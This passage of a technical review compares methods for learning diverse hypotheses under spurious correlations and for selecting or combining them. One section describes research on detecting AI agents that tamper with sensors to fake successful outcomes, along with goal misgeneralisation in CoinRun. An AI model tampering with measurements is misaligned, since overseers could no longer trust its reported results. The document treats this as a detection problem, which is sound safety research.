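If ACE selects one picture for each kind of conflict, it picks the camel on grass and the cow on sand. It then trains the first head to label the camel a cow and the cow a camel, and the second head to label both correctly. A slight initial difference between the heads thus grows until the first classifies by background and the second by animal. The two matched pictures do not enter the diversity loss.

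The developer chooses a number $b$, the smallest share of the unlabelled inputs on which the two rules are assumed to conflict. For $N$ unlabelled inputs, ACE selects the $k = bN/2$ most probable examples of each kind of conflict. The diversity loss is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{01}} \big[-\ln p_1(0|x) - \ln p_2(1|x)\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{10}} \big[-\ln p_1(1|x) - \ln p_2(0|x)\big]$$

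where $T_{01}$ contains the inputs selected for labels 0 and 1 from the first and second heads, and $T_{10}$ those selected for the reverse. ACE repeats the selection for every batch. In the image experiments a batch had 64 unlabelled images, so $b = 0.5$ means 16 of each kind. Training starts with $b$ at zero and raises it steadily to the chosen value.

The loss pushes both heads towards full confidence on the selected inputs. Under DivDis, a head can instead avoid the diversity penalty by giving both labels a probability of 0.5. Daniels and colleagues argue that confident predictions move decision boundaries into regions with few inputs, and they assume that human concepts also have their boundaries there. Because each head trains towards fixed labels, the heads can train together, whereas joint training was unstable with D-BAT's loss. Joint training also helps when neither rule is much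 simpler than the other, because D-BAT's first network may then learn a mixture of the two.

However, ACE can amplify only differences that already exist. If both heads confidently follow the background, a cow on sand may rank no higher than a cow on grass. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in active learning, where a model's uncertainty determines which examples a person should label. A model that has learned a spurious cue can be confidently wrong about examples that conflict with the cue, so its uncertainty does not reveal them. ACE is less exposed to this problem because it only ranks inputs and doesn't need either head to be very uncertain, but the conflicting examples must still tend to rank above the others.

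### The assumed share of conflicts

Daniels and colleagues prove that the spurious rule and the intended rule together minimize the ACE loss if the assumed number of each kind of conflict does not exceed the true number. In terms of the spurious ratio, this requires $b \le 1 - r$. DivDis and D-BAT each need a particular ratio for the same guarantee.

In the example with 15 conflicting pictures out of 100, $b = 0.1$ requires ten disagreements, which the intended pair can supply from the conflicting pictures alone. Setting $b = 0.5$ requires 50, so at least 35 must fall on pictures where both rules are right.

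A low $b$ is safer but less strict. With $b = 0.1$, the second head could follow the animal on ten of the conflicting pictures and the background on the other five and still have zero loss. The guarantee is therefore weak, and Daniels and colleagues note that ERM trivially passes the same test.

The two kinds of conflict may also differ in frequency. When half the CelebA-CC pictures are conflicting, 49% of all pictures show dark-haired women and only 1% show blond men. An even split with $b = 0.5$ would require a quarter of the pictures to show blond men. For such datasets, Daniels and colleagues pool both kinds and select the most probable conflicts overall. The even split worked better on balanced datasets and pooling on unbalanced ones, so a developer needs some idea of the balance between the two kinds as well as their total.

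*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) reduces reliance on spurious cues when training language models on human preferences. It selects a small number of ties, which are comparisons with no preferred response, but how many to select is also an open problem.

### ACE's results against DivDis and D-BAT

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE, with $b = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$, alongside DivDis and D-BAT at different spurious ratios. Averaged over the six datasets, ACE with $b = 0.5$ did better than DivDis and D-BAT at every ratio up to 0.5, where its assumption holds, but did poorly at higher ratios. With $b = 0.1$, ACE was best at a ratio of 0.9, and its accuracy fell as conflicts became more common.

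These scores cover both the cue and the intended feature, and the researchers used test labels to match heads to features. A developer usually needs only the intended feature. On Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis captured that feature better than the cue, so the combined score understates its practical value there.

The same issue appears in the test on the original Waterbirds, where the correlation is incomplete. The table gives accuracies in percent and, for the worst group, the variation between runs.

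| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, $b = 0.1$ | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| ACE, $b = 0.5$ | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |

ACE with $b = 0.5$ beat DivDis by almost 18 points at recognising backgrounds but by less than two at recognising birds. Its three-point lead in worst-group accuracy is smaller than DivDis's variation between runs. DivDis reached 81.0% in Lee and colleagues' experiment, well above either result here, so the comparison may depend heavily on training settings.

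Half the birds in the Waterbirds test set are on the wrong background, so both values of $b$ satisfy the assumption. Yet with $b = 0.1$, worst-group accuracy was only about three points higher than ERM's. ACE replaces an exact requirement on the spurious ratio with a lower limit on conflicts, but it works well only if that limit is reasonably close to the true proportion of conflicts.

ACE is easier to tune than DivDis or D-BAT when there are no labels from the new data. Daniels and colleagues chose its training settings using the total loss on held-out labelled and unlabelled data. This loss predicted ACE's test accuracy almost perfectly, but it predicted accuracy well for DivDis and D-BAT only when the spurious ratio suited the method.

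It is unknown how much ACE depends on the network. In these tests, Daniels and colleagues used a small network for the toy task, a ResNet-50 for every image dataset, and the language model BERT for text. The choice of network could matter a great deal because the heads' first disagreements determine which inputs ACE selects.

They also trained only two heads. With two labels, K heads can conflict in $2^K - 2$ ways, which is 30 for five heads and 62 for six. If $b = 0.5$ and a batch has 64 unlabelled images, 32 images are split evenly among the kinds of conflict. That is enough for one image each with five heads, but not with six. Pooling the conflicts avoids this problem, but it hasn't been tested with more than two heads.

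### Goals and faked measurements

A system can learn a spurious goal much as it can learn a spurious cue. In goal misgeneralisation, a system remains capable in a new situation but pursues a proxy that matched its intended goal only in training. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) uses the term "value extrapolation" for correctly extending a goal, preference or reward function to new situations.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated the problem in CoinRun, a video game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right end of each training level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, some agents missed it and ran to the end. This happened less often if some training levels had randomly placed coins, just as a few training images of cows on sand can help an image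 classifier.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied ACE to the game of the same name. The agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins but received no reward. ACE then produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end of the level and one for reaching the coin. A person could choose between them by comparing one image for each. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward.

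| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.7% |

The standard agent did little better than random moves to the right, so it mostly got the coin by running into it on the way. ACE did better even without the human choice, when it maximised the average of the two candidate rewards. But the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, so the paper's claim to solve the CoinRun challenge is too strong. The ACE agents also had extra training on levels with randomly placed coins. Giving the standard agent the same training with its original goal would show how much of the gain came from the extra training.

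Daniels and colleagues applied the 2025 version of ACE to another alignment problem, detecting tampered measurements. In this problem, an AI agent performs a task and sensors report whether the outcome is good. On a trusted dataset the sensors are always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the sensors report a good outcome" both fit every label. On an untrusted dataset the agent may have tampered with the sensors, and the goal is to tell real successes from faked ones.

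*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a closely related ambiguity. Even if every training label is correct, a system may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both strategies are optimal in training, but their predictions can differ on new data.

In the tampering task, the agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so the only possible conflict is that the sensors indicate success when the outcome is bad. The researchers therefore trained the heads to disagree only on such cases. This also identifies the intended head without labels from the untrusted data, because it is the one that predicts a bad outcome when the heads disagree.

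ACE was tested on two text datasets, "Diamond in a Vault" and "Generated Stories", using language models with 350 million and one billion parameters. The best method on both was a classifier trained to recognise evidence of tampering, with AUCs of 0.985 and 0.961 respectively. ACE came within 0.01 of it on "Diamond in a Vault". On "Generated Stories", ACE fell further behind but did much better than two simpler baselines, and DivDis scored between ACE and those baselines.

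The winning method learns from cases in which an agent tampered with some sensors and missed others. ACE does not use the untrusted measurements, so it might still work if an agent never missed a sensor. But the researchers set $b$ to 0.1, and about 10% of the untrusted cases were faked successes. Developers would not normally know this rate in advance, and the researchers did not test how a wrong guess would affect the result.

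### Disagreement on hard training examples

ACE still needs unlabelled data that contain conflicts. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues argue that such data are hard to find, or even to define, for a collection as varied as ImageNet. SED therefore applies D-BAT's diversity loss to the labelled training set and gives each example a weight that depends on how hard it is:

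$$w_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar{\ell}^{\,2}}$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the classification loss of the ensemble's combined prediction on example $n$, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average loss over the batch. If the average is 0.5, an example with a loss of 2 has a weight of 8 and an example with a loss of 0.1 has a weight of 0.4. Dividing by the squared average keeps the weights low early in training. A model that guesses among ImageNet's thousand classes has a loss of about 6.9, which gives an average weight of 0.14. The weights rise as the models improve and their errors become a better guide to which examples are hard.

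In SED, the diversity loss works directly against the classification loss on hard training examples, because all the models should predict the same label for each one. D-BAT largely avoids this conflict.

SED also reduces the computation needed to compare models. An ensemble of 50 models has 1,225 pairs, but SED computes the diversity loss for only one randomly chosen pair in each batch. With five models, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 53 seconds, compared with 585 seconds when SED compared all the pairs. The researchers describe the training computation as the same for any ensemble size, but an epoch with 50 models took 2,189 seconds, so only the number of comparisons per batch stays constant.

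The researchers tested SED on the pretrained transformer that had benefited little from DivDis and D-BAT's loss on ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains photographs that researchers selected because an earlier network misclassified them. The table gives the percent accuracy of the best single model and of all the models' averaged predictions.

| Method and number of models | Best model, ImageNet-A | Best model, ImageNet-R | Combined, ImageNet-A | Combined, ImageNet-R | Combined, ordinary ImageNet |
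|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 37.9 | 44.7 | 37.9 | 44.7 | 85.4 |
| Ordinary ensemble, varied settings, 5 | 38.5 | 45.4 | 39.9 | 46.5 | 85.4 |
| D-BAT's loss, 5 | 36.6 | 44.3 | 37.8 | 45.2 | 85.1 |
| SED, 5 | 38.3 | 45.3 | 43.0 | 48.7 | 85.3 |
| Ordinary ensemble, varied settings, 50 | 38.5 | 45.6 | 42.5 | 48.5 | 85.5 |
| SED, 50 | 39.0 | 45.8 | 50.6 | 53.8 | 83.6 |

SED clearly improved the combined predictions on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, but its best single model was no better than the best model from an ordinary ensemble with varied training settings. Going from 5 to 50 models raised the best model's accuracy by less than one point on both datasets. SED makes large ensembles practical, but little evidence suggests that they contain a better hypothesis.

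The improvement may not come from disagreement on hard examples either. When Rubinstein and colleagues compared all five models in every batch instead of a random pair, combined accuracy fell from 42.4% to 37.6% on ImageNet-A and from 48.1% to 44.9% on ImageNet-R, where it was lower than the ordinary ensemble's. They also noticed that sampling models at random sometimes increased diversity and accuracy without a diversity loss. When they selected about 18,000 hard images before training instead of adjusting the weights during training, accuracy hardly changed.

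The results also depend on the network. With a ResNet-18, SED and an ordinary ensemble both reached 20.8% on ImageNet-R, and SED was within 0.2 points of the ensemble on the other accuracy tests. Training only the last layer of the ResNet-18 does not explain this, because the transformer performed about equally well with one trained layer or two.

SED produced far more varied answers than D-BAT's loss, but part of this variety is useless for classification. With the settings that best detected corrupted photographs, the five models gave five different answers on essentially every image, and their combined accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 1%. Accuracy was 82.9% with the settings chosen to detect unfamiliar types of object.

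### Hard examples under a complete correlation

Hard examples are most useful when some of them contradict the cue. The original Waterbirds training set contains 240 such pictures, and a model that relies on the background has a high loss on them. With four models, SED's best hypothesis reached a worst-group accuracy of about 83%, compared with 76.5% for ERM, 78.3% for D-BAT and 87.2% for DivDis. SED used only the training data, while D-BAT and DivDis also used the validation images.

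SED uses labels to measure difficulty, so it can detect a confident mistake that ACE might miss. But *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) shows that similar, widely used difficulty scores depend largely on spurious features. This dependence may help SED find a bird on the wrong background, but a bird with unusual plumage may count as easy if its background is typical.

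Under a complete correlation, examples are hard for other reasons, such as blur or a background that is partly grass and partly sand. The background rule and the animal rule agree on every training picture, however the pictures are selected or weighted. If two models disagree about one of these pictures, at least one has departed from both rules.

Another problem is that the weights grow as the loss falls, since their average in a batch is $1/\bar{\ell}$. If the models fit an easy cue so well that the average loss falls to 0.001, the average weight rises to 1,000. The diversity loss then pushes strongly for disagreement on examples that both rules already classify correctly. Rubinstein and colleagues did not test SED under a complete correlation, and they say that more work is needed to determine when it should help.

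With SED, a developer therefore does not have to match the method to the spurious ratio of an unlabelled dataset, but SED depends on how many training examples contradict the cue. If none do, the developer still needs new data.

Altering the training images does not necessarily provide such data. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs each training image with a probability of 0.3, then trains several heads to classify the clear images correctly and to disagree on the blurred ones. This requires no unlabelled set or search for hard examples, and it suits the paper's aim of recognising unfamiliar satellite and aerial images. Blurring would not separate the two rules for cows and camels, because a blurred image of a cow on grass still shows both the cow and the grass.

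## Choosing one hypothesis or combining them

Most applications need one answer per input, so a developer with K hypotheses must either select one (disambiguation) or combine several into one model.

Selection cannot recover a rule that no hypothesis has learned. If one head classifies animals by the ground and another by the colour of the sky, extra labels for choosing between them will not produce a head that recognises the animals themselves. For this reason, Benoit and colleagues call diversification the critical stage and assume that the best hypothesis is then chosen. Their accuracies are upper bounds on what selection could achieve with the hypotheses they trained, since a developer with few labels may choose a worse one. A low accuracy therefore means that the set contains no good hypothesis. These bounds do not apply to combining hypotheses, because the combined model can be more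 accurate than any of its members.

### Three ways to choose

By default, DivDis asks a person to label the inputs on which the heads disagree most. It scores each unlabelled input $x$ by adding up the differences between the heads' predictions:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i \neq j} \lvert h_i(x) - h_j(x) \rvert$$

With two classes, $h_i(x)$ can be the probability that head $i$ gives to "cow". If two heads give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 for an image of a cow on sand, they differ by 0.8. They might differ by only 0.05 for a cow on grass. The person labels the $m$ inputs with the highest scores, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right.

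*Active Learning of Robust Models* describes how a single model's uncertainty fails to flag examples the model gets confidently wrong. This problem affects DivDis less because another head may predict something different from the first on those examples.

The second method is to label random inputs. A developer can do this before training, because the choice doesn't depend on the heads, but some labels go to inputs where the heads agree. On MNIST-CIFAR, Lee and colleagues found that one label was enough to choose the better head when they labeled the image on which the heads disagreed most. With random images, 32 labels were enough.

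The third method, inspecting heat maps, needs no labels from the new data. In the MNIST-CIFAR example, heat maps linked one head to the digit and the other to the photograph, so a developer who knows that the photograph matters can choose the right head from a single training image. Lee and colleagues suggest automating the comparison for datasets in which people have already outlined the objects.

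Heat maps are most useful when the cue and the intended feature occupy different parts of the image. They would help much less with cues that cover the whole image, such as the colour of a tissue stain or traces of JPEG compression.

### How many labels a choice needs

When two heads disagree in a two-class task, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the better head is right on 90% of disputed inputs. One label for a random disputed input then identifies it with probability 0.90. With three labels, the developer keeps the head that is right at least twice, and the probability rises to

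$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

Five labels raise the probability of identifying the better head to 0.991. If that head is right on only 60% of disputed inputs, the probability is 0.648 with three labels and 0.787 with fifteen.

The choice also matters less in the second case. If the heads disagree on a share $d$ of all inputs and the better one is right on a share $q$ of those, their accuracies differ by

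$$\Delta = dq - d(1-q) = d(2q-1)$$

With $d = 0.5$, the gap is 40 percentage points at $q = 0.9$ but only 10 at $q = 0.6$.

Lee and colleagues prove a general bound for labels drawn at random from the new data. To select the best of K heads with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m = \frac{2}{\Delta^2} \ln\frac{2K}{\delta}$$

labels, where $\Delta$ is the gap in error between the best head and the second best. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured error rate is likely to be from the true one. If every head's measured error is within $\Delta/2$ of its true error, the best head also has the lowest measured error.

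For two heads with a gap of 40 points and a 5% chance of choosing the wrong one, the bound gives 55 labels. With 64 heads it gives 99, so the number of labels needed is not the main obstacle to training many hypotheses. The gap has a much larger effect. For two heads that differ by five points, the bound rises to about 3,500 labels, although choosing the wrong head then loses only five points.

The bound is also very cautious. In the example with $d = 0.5$ and $q = 0.9$, six random labels include three disputed inputs on average, and three are enough to identify the better head with probability 0.972.

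Neither calculation quite describes DivDis's default method, because the most disputed inputs are not a random sample. They might all be of one kind, such as dark-haired women in CelebA-CC, in which case sixteen labels could provide little more information than one independent label.

Choosing with so few labels also requires the labels to be correct. If a tenth of them are wrong, the probability of choosing the better head in the first example falls from 0.90 to 0.82 with one label and from 0.972 to 0.914 with three. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports a related problem on Squares, an artificial image dataset. Selecting models by their validation score worked when the researchers knew which images contained the cue. When an automatic method supplied that information, the 20 models with the best validation scores varied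 widely on test data, mainly because of wrong annotations on the few validation images that contradicted the correlation.

Lee and colleagues found that DivDis did better with four target labels than two baselines did with 128 on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. One baseline added the labelled examples to the training set and ran ERM. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), trained a network with ERM, then retrained its last layer on the labelled examples.

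DivDis's advantage is plausible because it uses the labels only to choose between two finished heads, whereas DFR uses them to fit a layer of weights. DivDis had also learned from unlabelled target images, which the baselines did not use. But the baselines received examples chosen with knowledge of the cue. ERM's extra examples all contradicted the correlation, and DFR's were balanced across groups. With many more labels the ranking could reverse, because retraining can keep improving a model, while selection can do no better than the best head.

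### Tuning and choosing without target labels

Lee and colleagues argue that accuracy on held-out source data is enough to tune DivDis without target labels, and they found the same pattern on CelebA as on Waterbirds.

Both tests used the original datasets, in which some training examples contradict the cue. In Waterbirds, the background doesn't match the bird in 5% of training pictures. A rule based only on the background misclassifies these, so its accuracy on the source data can reach at most about 95%, while a rule based on the bird can reach 100%. Source accuracy can therefore help identify the intended rule, but not when the correlation is complete, because both rules can then reach 100%.

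Source accuracy can even favour the wrong model if the cue predicts the training labels better than the intended feature does. This happens in a two-class version of coloured MNIST, where colour matches the label in 80% or 90% of the images in each training set but only 10% of test images. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) reports results for invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features with the same relation to the label in several training sets. Its test accuracy was 10.2% when the trained model was chosen by source accuracy, and 58.5% when it was chosen by accuracy on data from the test distribution.

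To choose a head without target labels, the developer needs other knowledge about the intended feature, such as where it appears in the image or, as in ACE's sensor-tampering task, which answer is correct when the heads disagree.

### When an average beats every member

WiSE-FT averages the weights of two versions of one network. Here, one version is CLIP, pretrained on images paired with text, and the other is CLIP after further training on ImageNet. The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet and on five related datasets with other photographs, drawings or unusual views. The figures come from *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023).

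| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | A | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 49.8 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 70.9 | 65.6 | 36.7 | 46.3 | 49.6 |
| Average of the two (WiSE-FT) | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 57.3 |

Picking the better of the two original models for each of the five related datasets would average 59.9%, while WiSE-FT averages 63.0%.

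Lin and colleagues found that WiSE-FT was right on many images that both models got wrong, so its gain did not come only from one model correcting the other. The reverse, where both models were right and WiSE-FT was wrong, happened on only about 0.5% of each dataset.

They explain this with an example of three animals. In training, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, camels have brown fur and stand on sand, and dogs have black fur and stand on a floor. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and the other uses its shape and fur. The table shows both models' scores for a brown dog on grass.

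| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are wrong, but they make different mistakes. Averaging halves the score of each wrong answer and leaves the score for "dog" unchanged.

Averaging the scores of models that are all wrong can give the right label only if there are at least three classes. With two classes, two wrong models both score the same wrong label higher, so their average does too. On Waterbirds, which has two classes, averaging two models' scores can correct an error only if one of the models is already right.

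Lin and colleagues extend the example to many spurious features, each of which independently becomes random with probability $p$ in the new data. Suppose a model uses two invariant features, which always indicate the true class, and three spurious ones. If all three spurious features point to the same wrong class, they outvote the invariant features. With three classes, this happens for a particular wrong class with probability $(p/3)^3$, or 2.7% at $p = 0.9$. Combining this model with another that uses five different features gives four invariant and six spurious features. A particular wrong class then wins outright only if at least five of the six spurious features point to it and none points to the true class, which happens about 0.5% of the time. In simulations that also included ties and noise, accuracy rose from 86.6% for each model to 97.4% for the pair.

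To test this with trained networks, Lin and colleagues added 32 coloured patches to images of handwritten digits. Each patch's colour predicted the label perfectly in training and became random with probability $p$ in the test. In a control dataset, all the patches in each image had the same colour, so there was only one cue. The researchers combined the outputs of ordinary networks with different random starting weights, and the table gives their test accuracy at $p = 0.8$.

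| Networks combined | 32 separate cues | One cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 62.0% | 27.8% |
| 8 | 63.5% | 27.7% |
| 16 | 64.9% | 27.8% |

Combining networks helped with 32 cues because different networks relied on different patches, so each patch had less influence. It didn't help with one cue, since every network learned the same rule. The benefit also shrinks as more cues fail. At $p = 0.9$, combining sixteen networks reached only 34.5% on the dataset with separate cues.

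Averaging two models can also do worse than using the better model alone. In Lin and colleagues' analysis, this happens when one model has learned several invariant features and the other none. It can also happen when one model is overconfident and dominates the average. The fine-tuned CLIP model was right on 37% of ImageNet-A images, but its average confidence on them was above 70%. When Lin and colleagues used training techniques that reduce overconfidence, average accuracy on the five related datasets rose from 63.0% to 64.9%. Scaling down the fine-tuned model's weights before averaging gave nearly the same accuracy.

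### New inputs and changed correlations

Ramé and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about spurious cues. Their method, DiWA (Diverse Weight Averaging), trains several networks from the same pretrained starting point with slightly different settings and averages their weights. They divide the expected squared error of an average of $M$ networks into

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance} + \text{locality}$$

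Bias is the difference between the true answer and the average prediction over all possible training runs. Variance measures how much the predictions of individual runs scatter around that average, and covariance measures how much different runs deviate from it in the same direction. The locality term grows as the networks' weights move apart, because averaging very different weights can produce a network that does not work.

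Averaging more networks reduces the error from variance but not the error from bias. Under simplifying assumptions, Ramé and colleagues show that variance increases when the inputs look unlike the training data, and that bias increases when the relation between inputs and labels changes. If every network classifies cows and camels by background, their average prediction for a cow on sand is "camel", and adding more such networks does not change it.

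The experiments support this distinction. DomainBed is a collection of five image datasets, including Office-Home, in which mainly the appearance of the inputs changes. Averaging 60 networks gave an accuracy of 68.0% on DomainBed, compared with 65.6% for single networks with the same initialisation. On Office-Home, accuracy rose from 69.4% to 72.8%. But on the two-class version of coloured MNIST, averaging 20 networks gave 10.6%, compared with 10.3% for a single network.

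Averaging can still help when correlations change. The colours in Lin and colleagues' experiment also stop predicting the label, yet averaging helped when there were 32 separate cues. Different networks had learned different cues, so many of their errors counted as variance. The result on their control dataset agrees with Ramé and colleagues' result, because all the networks shared one cue and made the same errors. The benefit depends on the networks relying on different cues, and ordinary retraining provides little such variety when one cue is much simpler than the rest.

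A diversity loss could add the missing variety, but averaging the resulting weights may not work. Ramé and colleagues found that averaging works only when the weights are similar enough, which usually requires a shared starting point and similar training settings. Networks trained to be very different may have to be combined through their predictions instead, which requires running every network on each input.

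### Joining features instead of predictions

*Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* (Leng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces DOREEN (Diversity-Founded Rich Feature Learning), which postpones the choice until the networks have learned their features.

1. Train two or more networks together on the labelled data, with a diversity loss that penalises similar internal features both within a network and between networks.
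2. Join the networks' features into one longer list.
3. Train a new classifier on that list with an objective that favours rules that work equally well in several environments.

An environment is a part of the training data collected under particular conditions, such as the images from one hospital. Leng and colleagues use V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between environments, as one of their objectives for the third step. Suppose 90% of the animals in one photo collection stand on their usual background, and 80% do in another. A rule based on the background has error rates of 10% and 20%, while a rule based on the animal makes no errors in either collection, so V-REx favours the rule based on the animal.

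DOREEN therefore uses information about which environment each training example came from instead of target labels. It also needs no unlabelled target data, which Leng and colleagues consider expensive and often impractical to obtain. But the environments must differ in a way that helps separate the rules. If every animal in both collections stands on its usual background, both rules have zero error everywhere and V-REx cannot separate them.

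Leng and colleagues tested DOREEN on the two-class version of coloured MNIST and on a variant with a more extreme spurious correlation. They compared it with ERM and with FeAT, an earlier method that learns new features from examples the current model gets wrong. The table gives test accuracy in percent with an ordinary classifier and with one trained by V-REx.

| Source of features | Standard, ordinary classifier | Standard, V-REx | Extreme, ordinary classifier | Extreme, V-REx |
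|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 12.4 | 66.0 | 10.0 | 49.0 |
| FeAT | 17.3 | 70.8 | 9.9 | 49.7 |
| DOREEN | 17.7 | 69.6 | 18.6 | 56.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from the invariance objective. On the standard dataset, switching to V-REx added more than 50 points with any of the three sets of features. With V-REx in place, replacing ERM's features with DOREEN's added less than four points. Diverse features alone did little, because an ordinary classifier using them still relied on colour.

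DOREEN had its clearest advantage on the extreme variant, where FeAT has few errors to learn from. However, DOREEN's score of 56.7% is still close to guessing. A method that diversifies features within a single network reached 55.3%, so using several networks may add little.

On Camelyon17, labelled OOD data improved accuracy much more than DOREEN's features did. With V-REx, accuracy was 78.0% for DOREEN's features and 71.6% for ERM's, but both varied by more than six points between runs. With DFR, which retrains the last layer on labelled OOD data, accuracy was 96.9% and 95.1%, respectively. Leng and colleagues did not compare DOREEN with DivDis or D-BAT because those methods require unlabelled OOD data.

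### When to select and when to combine

Choosing one hypothesis makes most sense when there are a few candidates and one is clearly better. Suppose one head classifies cows and camels by background, another classifies them perfectly by the animal, and the two disagree on half the new pictures. When they disagree, the average of their predictions follows the more confident head. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the average is right on half of those pictures and 75% of all pictures, compared with 100% for the animal head alone. D-BAT's result on Waterbirds fits this pattern, since the better network did slightly better alone than in combination.

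Combining models makes more sense when they have different weaknesses and none is clearly best. On ImageNet-A, for example, SED's combined predictions improved even though its best single model did not. If all the models rely on the same spurious cue, neither choosing one nor combining them helps, and the developer needs new hypotheses or data that contradict the cue. If the training data comes from several environments in which the cue's reliability varies, a developer can instead join the models' features and train for invariance.

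A few labels can help a developer decide whether to select one head or combine them. In a two-class task, suppose the developer labels ten random inputs on which two heads disagree. If one head is right on nine, selecting it is reasonable. If each is right on five, the heads probably have similar overall accuracy, so selection would gain little and averaging is worth testing. These labels don't measure accuracy on the inputs where the heads agree, and both may be wrong there. The developer also needs labels for a random sample of all the new data to find out whether the final model is accurate enough to use.
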